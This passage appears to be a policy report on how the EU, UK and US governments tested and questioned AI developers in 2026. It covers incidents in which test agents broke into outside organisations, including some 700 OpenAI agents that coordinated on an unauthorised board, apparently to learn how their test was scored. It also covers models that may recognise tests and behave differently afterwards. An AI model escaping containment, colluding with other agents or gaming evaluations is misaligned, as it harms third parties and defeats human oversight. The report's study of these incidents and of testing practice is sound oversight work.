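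ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5.1, the newest version, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that UK AISI did not either. ENISA specialises in cybersecurity, so its tests may reveal little about biological weapons or deception, which the AI Office must also consider. The Commission announced only that testing had begun, so its announcement is not yet evidence about the model.

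A European official told the news agency AFP that the same delay could happen again, according to *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* in La Gazette France. The AI Office's new power to ask for access to a model might not help much if the US government forbids the developer to grant it.

### The notices of July

In July OpenAI told the Commission that models it was testing had entered Hugging Face's computer systems. Anthropic told the Commission that models it was testing had entered the systems of three organisations, which it did not name publicly. Commission officials said at a briefing on 31 July that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express. One official left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally.

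This notice came early relative to the publicity, but not always relative to the incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cases dated back to April. OpenAI was quicker. Its August 2026 technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible to 20 July. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, so OpenAI had reason to expect that its part would become public.

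Anthropic's report gave officials its account of the incidents. Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice* says that the company reviewed more than 141,000 tests and found that three versions of Claude had entered outside systems. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that helped it run the tests, for leaving the models connected to the internet, and said that Claude had never tried to escape from its test environment.

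The number of tests reviewed is useful because it shows that Anthropic did more than describe cases it had already noticed. But dividing three organisations by 141,000 tests does not give a rate of danger. A model can break into a real company only if a test gives it some way to reach one, and the total does not show how many tests did. Anthropic also carried out the review itself and decided what counted as an incident.

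Officials also had an outside account of the OpenAI case. In an investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. News coverage could easily have given a different impression. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, for example, says that the agents were looking for the solution to their test.

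The difference matters for deciding what to require of developers. If agents are only looking for the answers, a developer can remove much of the incentive by storing the answers elsewhere, but that would do less to stop agents that are investigating the scoring system.

In November the Commission was still asking developers how many incidents there had been in total and how far they had affected Europe, so none of these reports had settled either question. Euronews reported that the OpenAI incident had affected customers in the EU. According to Hardwareluxx, Hugging Face's own review found no effect on other customer-facing models, data sets or software packages. The two accounts could both be true if "affected" means something different in each.

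### Later notice in Australia

Australia's government heard about an incident of its own much later. OpenAI reportedly told it on 10 September that an agent had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, 12 weeks earlier.

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents may well have contributed to the difference, even though the Commission could not yet fine anyone in July. But two notices are too few to show that it did, and Anthropic's cases also reached the Commission up to three months after they happened.

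The date a developer discovers an incident would be a better basis for comparison. A report made 12 weeks after an incident could come from a company that found the incident in its records that same day, or from one that had known for most of that time and stayed silent. To tell these cases apart, regulators should ask when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it first told a government.

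### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August, but sources differ on the day. Mondaq gives 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, gives 24 August. The later date cannot be right for the first requests, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Mätzler is also a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he is well placed to know when the requests arrived.

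The legal form of the requests is also confusing. The Commission can ask for information by a simple request or by a formal decision. Mätzler says that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", while Mondaq calls the requests legally binding. Mondaq also says that nobody has to answer a simple request, but it says this about AI systems, and models come under a different article of the law. Euractiv reports that model developers are legally required to answer, but that the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for not answering.

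The August letters were most likely simple requests, which developers had a duty to answer but could ignore once without being fined. A fine of 3% of turnover was therefore a less immediate threat than some accounts suggest. A false or misleading answer is riskier than silence, because the Commission can fine a company for it without asking again.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, described the safety questions to Euractiv. They fell under three headings:

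- **Security:** how developers protect their models, both physically and against hackers, so that neither people nor AI can steal them.
- **External evaluation:** how much access developers give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the safety recommendations they receive.
- **Monitoring:** how developers keep track of the way people use a model after its release.

She gave more detail in a speech on 9 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the security questions also covered whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

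The questions about outside evaluators could fill a gap in the public evidence. Charnock and colleagues had to rely on public information about evaluators' access, but the AI Office can ask developers directly. With comparable answers from several of them, it could judge whether a week of testing was normal or unusually short, and decide what the code's requirement of "appropriate" access should mean.

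The AI Office may not have comparable answers from all providers. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider, because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. The AI Office may therefore have written answers from some companies and only notes of conversations with others. A company could also be more careful in a written answer, since it can be fined for misleading the Commission.

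The AI Office also wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The recipients included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, but some companies received letters because they had ignored informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers published only sketchy summaries or none at all. This is evidence that a legal duty to publish does not by itself make developers publish.

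### The claim that voluntary documents fell short

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the Commission documents voluntarily. In Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Luca Bertuzzi reported on 14 October that the AI Office had found these documents insufficient and had sent both companies requests for information. Several other outlets repeated the claim, including Hardwareluxx and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), but they all took it from Euronews. Constantin writes that her publication had not verified it.

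The claim is still credible. Virkkunen later said on the record that the Commission had received reports of incidents but lacked an overall picture. However, "insufficient" could mean that the companies had left out something important or only that the AI Office had further questions. Nobody outside the Commission and the two companies can tell which without seeing the documents.

### Whether the Act covers models under test

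The incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether the exemption applies when a test harms somebody else. The table lists four positions. Euronews reported the first and third, and AFP reported the other two.

| Who | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Barry Scannell, partner at the law firm William Fry | No. The Act does not cover development and testing, and it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service |
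| Four members of the European Parliament | No, and legislators should close the gap |
| An unnamed Commission official | Not during the test itself, but it does once a model escapes and affects the EU market |
| Thomas Regnier, Commission spokesman | Yes, even in the testing phase, if a loss of control has consequences in the EU, such as a cyberattack |

The members of parliament's opinion is significant evidence against the Commission, because one of them, Brando Benifei, was among the main architects of the Act. They also want stricter rules for developers, so they have no obvious reason to understate what the law already covers. But legislators' later opinions do not bind a court, and these members were arguing for new legislation, which is easier to justify if the existing law has a gap.

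The Commission compares the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. This explains why the Commission would want to intervene, but not whether the Act allows it to. A better legal argument might start from the exemption's limits, since Hardwareluxx notes that it does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test meets this description when the model reaches a real company's servers, but a developer would reply that it had not planned a real-world test.

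Anthropic's cases fit the Commission's theory less well than OpenAI's. The unnamed official spoke of a model that "escapes the testing environment", but Anthropic denies that Claude escaped, because the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Regnier's phrase, "loss of control", is broader and might cover a mistake by the people running the test. Mythos 5 was one of the models involved, and the exemption would be much weaker for any test run after Anthropic began supplying the model to customers in the EU.

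The outcome will affect what evidence regulators can obtain. If Scannell is right, the AI Office can demand documents about a model on the market but has to rely on the developer's goodwill for documents about accidents that happened while the model was still being tested. Those accidents may be the earliest warning that a model is dangerous. But as Kolt and colleagues warned about disclosure duties, a developer that expects a legal investigation after every accident might test less or avoid the most realistic tests.

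### Replies and further questions

AFP reported that several providers had complied with the Commission's requests by early October, although the Commission did not name them. The Commission presented this as proof that the Act was working as intended. That overstates the evidence, since a company can reply on time and still leave out the most important information.

In October Virkkunen also met the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission had appointed in June. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes the panel's role as advising the AI Office and national authorities. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the experts were concerned that many incidents might go unreported and that leading developers' security was inadequate for the models they were building. Punto Informatico's *Commissione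 europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen's speech to the panel mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluation organisations, in addition to the two organisations in the news.

The inclusion of evaluators is awkward because the system depends on them. If some evaluators cannot contain the models they work with, giving them deeper access will increase risk as well as improve the evidence. The AI Office may need to ask evaluators the same security questions it asks developers.

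On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time specifically about the incidents. Virkkunen announced this in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had answered the first requests and the AI Office was still analysing the replies, 11 weeks after it had sent those requests. It now wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible.

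She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press instead of from the developers, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Bloomberg's September article supports the second point. It says that OpenAI's agents had coordinated on undetected message boards for months before the attack on Hugging Face. Developers can't report what they don't know, even when required to, so the questions about monitoring may prove more valuable than those about individual incidents.

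Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources date the questions about the incidents to October, while Virkkunen dated them to November. The Commission may have made an earlier, less formal approach, or the sources may have been mistaken. Virkkunen's date is safer to use because she gave it publicly, only days after the event.

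The same sources suggested that the Commission could also get around the testing exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. This argument might suit Anthropic's cases better because it would not require showing that a model had escaped. The Commission would still have to persuade a court that the duty to assess risks applies at that stage.

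Proceedings could also worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Benifei doubts whether the AI Office has enough political support and independence to apply the law. Both pressures are unrelated to the quality of the evidence but could influence what the Commission does with it.

A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had not announced that it had found either company in breach of the Act.

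## Case report: government testing in the United States and the United Kingdom

The European Commission had to wait for developers to answer its letters or offer it a model. The British and American governments run their own tests, so their officials can get evidence that no company wrote. But they get the models through agreements with developers, and both governments keep much of what they learn private. In the summer of 2026, the White House also withheld the rules under which it reviews models.

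### What UK AISI asks for and what it gives back

Developers voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test their models, often before release. *Early lessons*, a post from before the institute took that name in February 2025, lists what it needs from them: a version of the model without safety training, the ability to switch off other safeguards, permission to fine-tune the model, regular conversations with the developer's technical staff, and the results of the developer's own tests. This is much deeper access than most outside evaluators get.

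The institute tries to report to the developer before release so that the developer can fix problems. It does not reveal its full testing method, and it seeks guarantees that the developer will not log the test prompts, because a developer that kept the prompts could train its next model on them.

The institute publishes selected results. It had reported tests of four language models by the time of the post, and in 2026 it published cyber results such as Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts. It gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, so other researchers can build similar tests without seeing its questions. Only staff who need developers' commercial secrets or methods for removing safeguards can see them. Informing government is part of the institute's job, and its testers can draw on national security information, so ministers presumably learn more than the public does,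 though outsiders can't easily judge how much more.

The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. It notes that a low score in one area of hacking does not show that a model would be of little help in another, and that testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do. It also acknowledges that experts who probe a model by hand usually try each scenario only once.

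To cope with short deadlines, the institute writes its methods and a draft report, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make, before it receives the model. This makes it harder for testers to pick out the most striking result afterwards. Outsiders could check that the testers kept to this plan only if the institute published it too.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that in May 2026 it announced expanded ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI mostly studies national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An Italian news report, TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, says that CAISI's teams can examine unreleased models whose safeguards have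 been reduced or removed.

Some of CAISI's work is public. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported that agents built on one of them were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. Anyone can download the DeepSeek models, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them, and outsiders could try to repeat the work. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI also published joint reports with the British institute on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

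Officials who judge the field from the reports a government chooses to release may be misled, because a government has more reason to publicise a foreign rival's failings than those of a domestic company whose cooperation it needs. Hatheway makes a related criticism of CAISI, noting that it describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and arguing that it is not independent of industry influence. She allows that its security tests may be rigorous, and bases her criticism on its role rather than on evidence that it softened any results.

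### The framework of summer 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Mondaq attributes the order to the arrival of models, such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the order assigns model reviews to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the homeland security department's cybersecurity agency.

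Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the framework, summarises the order's terms. The agencies had 60 days to create classified benchmarks for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to write a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to such a model before supplying it to anyone else. The government would then help choose "trusted partners" who could use the model early.

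The 30-day period before release is a maximum, although some news reports say that developers must submit models 30 days ahead. The US government's exclusive access may matter more than the length of the period. Taken literally, the exclusivity would keep a model from UK AISI, METR and every other outside tester until the US government had finished. If the developer had a fixed launch date, those testers might have only a few days with the model before release.

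The order states that the framework is not a licensing requirement. But ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that led the company to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within 90 minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A developer that saw this might hesitate to turn down a voluntary review.

The government was also reviewing models before it had finished the framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched in July, and that Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model.

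On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe it. The next day, White House staff went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said only participating companies would see the details. The order did not require publication. It made the benchmarking process classified, but not the framework. The official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

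### The records request

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the reviews. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or the thresholds based on them.

The group sued on 1 September. In its motion, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month, with an index justifying anything they withheld. It argued that ordinary delays would make the information useless, because developers release new models every few weeks or months.

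The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made the first release quickly, producing 132 pages by mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the office had redacted nearly everything of substance. The pages showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions, but revealed almost nothing about the tests. Gary Marcus is a prominent critic of the AI industry and wrote with some sarcasm, but he reproduced images of the first 20 pages and linked to the full file, so readers can check his description.

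Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies that it was withholding every relevant record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index, which covers 30 records and 60 pages.

| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
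|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers national security, and Exemption 3 covers material that another law protects, in this case a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers privileged material such as legal advice and internal deliberations.

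The government's use of Exemption 1, which applies only to properly classified records, is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the statement may have been wrong or incomplete. Exemption 5 also seems poorly suited to a finished document that the White House had already discussed with companies, although a court might accept part of the claim. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any of the exemptions by early November.

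The government pointed to a draft of an executive order for the legal authority behind the reviews. This suggests it may have no separate document naming a law that authorises them, but the index doesn't prove that.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the administration refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The group's lead lawyer had told Marcus that she expected an agreement on a timetable for producing records. If the agreement covered only a timetable, the government could have kept to it and still claimed exemptions.

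The index lists the framework as seven pages long, which is probably too short to contain detailed test questions. It also lists messages showing that by June, weeks before the date on the framework, the government was telling developers which partners it had cleared.

### What Congress could see

Protect Democracy says in its complaint that Congress had not seen the rules either. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, accused Trump of failing to protect the country from the dangers of AI, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. Marcus also links to a story in *The Hill* about a bipartisan push for government AI testing. A law requiring more tests would not by itself let the public, or even most legislators, read the results.

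Congress did have some leverage. In July the administration had launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. It appears to depend on legal protections for companies that share such information, and these were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them. A senior official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Legislators could therefore have asked to see GOLD EAGLE's terms before voting on renewal. They had less leverage over the model reviews, which the protections do not authorise.

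State legislators also have an interest in knowing which tests federal agencies already run, because it would help them decide what tests to require. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, lists a declaration by California state senator Josh Becker among the documents supporting Protect Democracy's motion.

### Which government tests first

In September the secrecy of American testing began to affect British testing. On the 25th, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026), in the London newspaper City AM, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from UK AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

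Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays a report by Politico, which broke the story, that the companies were to wait until the US government had tested the models. The headlines left out this condition. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later refused to release the framework. A senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

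UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. He said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and that its relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This careful wording does not commit the institute to testing every important model. The British government responded to the news by saying that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

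Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. *ΗΠΑ*, on the Greek news site enikos.gr, reports that the company said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad as soon as possible. As with the EU's cybersecurity agency, it is hard to tell how much of the delay was Anthropic's choice.

The White House had reversed its position by about 12 October, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits this news to The Telegraph. Even with access restored, UK AISI may have to test in a hurry or after release if American agencies still go first and take the full 30 days.

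The order in which governments test a model also affects officials in countries that do no testing themselves. UK AISI publishes some of its findings, so a delay in its testing could leave these officials with only the developer's system card on launch day. Earlier testing by US agencies would not help them if the agencies kept the results secret.

The episode shows that a voluntary arrangement guarantees Britain little. Business Standard calls UK AISI the world's best-funded government AI body, but its funding could not make up for lacking access to a model that a foreign government had asked the developer to hold back.

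### The case for secrecy

Some results are dangerous to publish. If government testers find that a model can break into a common type of industrial control system, a detailed report could help attackers before the operators have fixed the flaw. A columnist for Semafor argues that the reviews are mainly useful for giving the US government advance knowledge of what is coming. He thinks this knowledge could help with both cyber defence and attack, and that a government would want to keep it private anyway.

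Tests can also lose their value once developers know them. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) applies Goodhart's law, the observation that people judged by a measure start to pursue it instead of the goal behind it. A model trained on the test questions would score better without being safer. This is partly why UK AISI guards its methods.

Keeping test scenarios secret is less useful against a model that can tell it is being tested. A model could infer this from an artificial scenario even if the government had never disclosed it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that such a model might behave well in the test and differently after release. Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators deeper access, including access to a model's internal activity. Apollo provides that kind of testing and would benefit from the change, but this doesn't affect the technical argument.

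### The case against it

If outsiders can't examine the tests, they can't find mistakes like the misleading virology score in OpenAI's report on o3. TecnoAndroid points out that when a model causes harm after release, they also can't know whether the review was unfinished, the tests were out of date or the agencies skipped a check. Nor can they tell whether the definition of a covered model is too narrow, which would let dangerous models escape review, or too broad, which would leave understaffed agencies with too many models to test properly.

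Protect Democracy also draws a comparison with the Hugging Face break-in. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and outside evaluators had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. But developers and evaluators now working on remedies can't find out whether the government's reviews test for the same failure, so they may duplicate the government's work or leave a gap that each side thinks the other has covered.

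The group's lawyer also told Marcus that secret criteria encourage corruption. An administration could clear a favoured company's model quickly and delay a rival's, and neither investors nor courts could easily prove it. Nobody has produced evidence that reviewers favoured a company under the framework, although the secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling". The Semafor columnist agreed that secrecy does not inspire confidence, but was less alarmed. He suspected that the government had little to hide because the science of testing is so immature. If he is right, publishing the framework would embarrass the government somewhat but do it little other harm.

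The arguments for secrecy mostly concern test questions and results, whereas Protect Democracy asked for rules and names. Without revealing any test questions, a government can publish how it selects models, how long it keeps them, which agencies take part and what happens after a bad result. UK AISI has described its stages of testing, its tools and the access it needs, and this has not made its tests worthless. The names of trusted partners are a harder case, because publishing them would show spies which organisations to target for early access to a powerful hacking model.

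### The promise of external auditors

On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

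The word "or" gives the companies a lot of leeway, because an evaluator, unlike an auditor, might run only a few tests on one model. A developer could arguably keep the promise by hiring a small organisation for a week.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. It received four and had reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

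SecureBio could report the shortfall because AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. An official who knows that testers had only four days can give less weight to a reassuring result. If the accord's auditors adopted the same standard, their reports would be more useful even if the companies gave them no more time.

Ensuring that evaluators are independent is harder. In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture is also a business partner that promotes Anthropic's products to other firms, and neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press materials. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares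 a building with some of their staff. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few people able to do the work.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) accepts that leading companies have committed to giving outsiders access and asks how to make the results useful. The distinction between access and evidence matters to officials because an evaluator may spend six months inside a company and still produce nothing a regulator can use, if the contract forbids publication or the report omits the model's version and the number of attempts. By contrast, UK AISI's ten attempts at a simulated attack were useful to ministers because the institute reported the conditions.

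More access won't help much if the tests themselves are unsuitable. An earlier Brookings article, *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), concluded that many existing methods do not suit agents, which act on their own over long periods and interact with other systems. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more as testers move from a single model to a group of agents, and called the situation "a mess". Even with full access to OpenAI's offices, an auditor who tested one agent at a time would probably have missed the coordination behind the Hugging Face attack.
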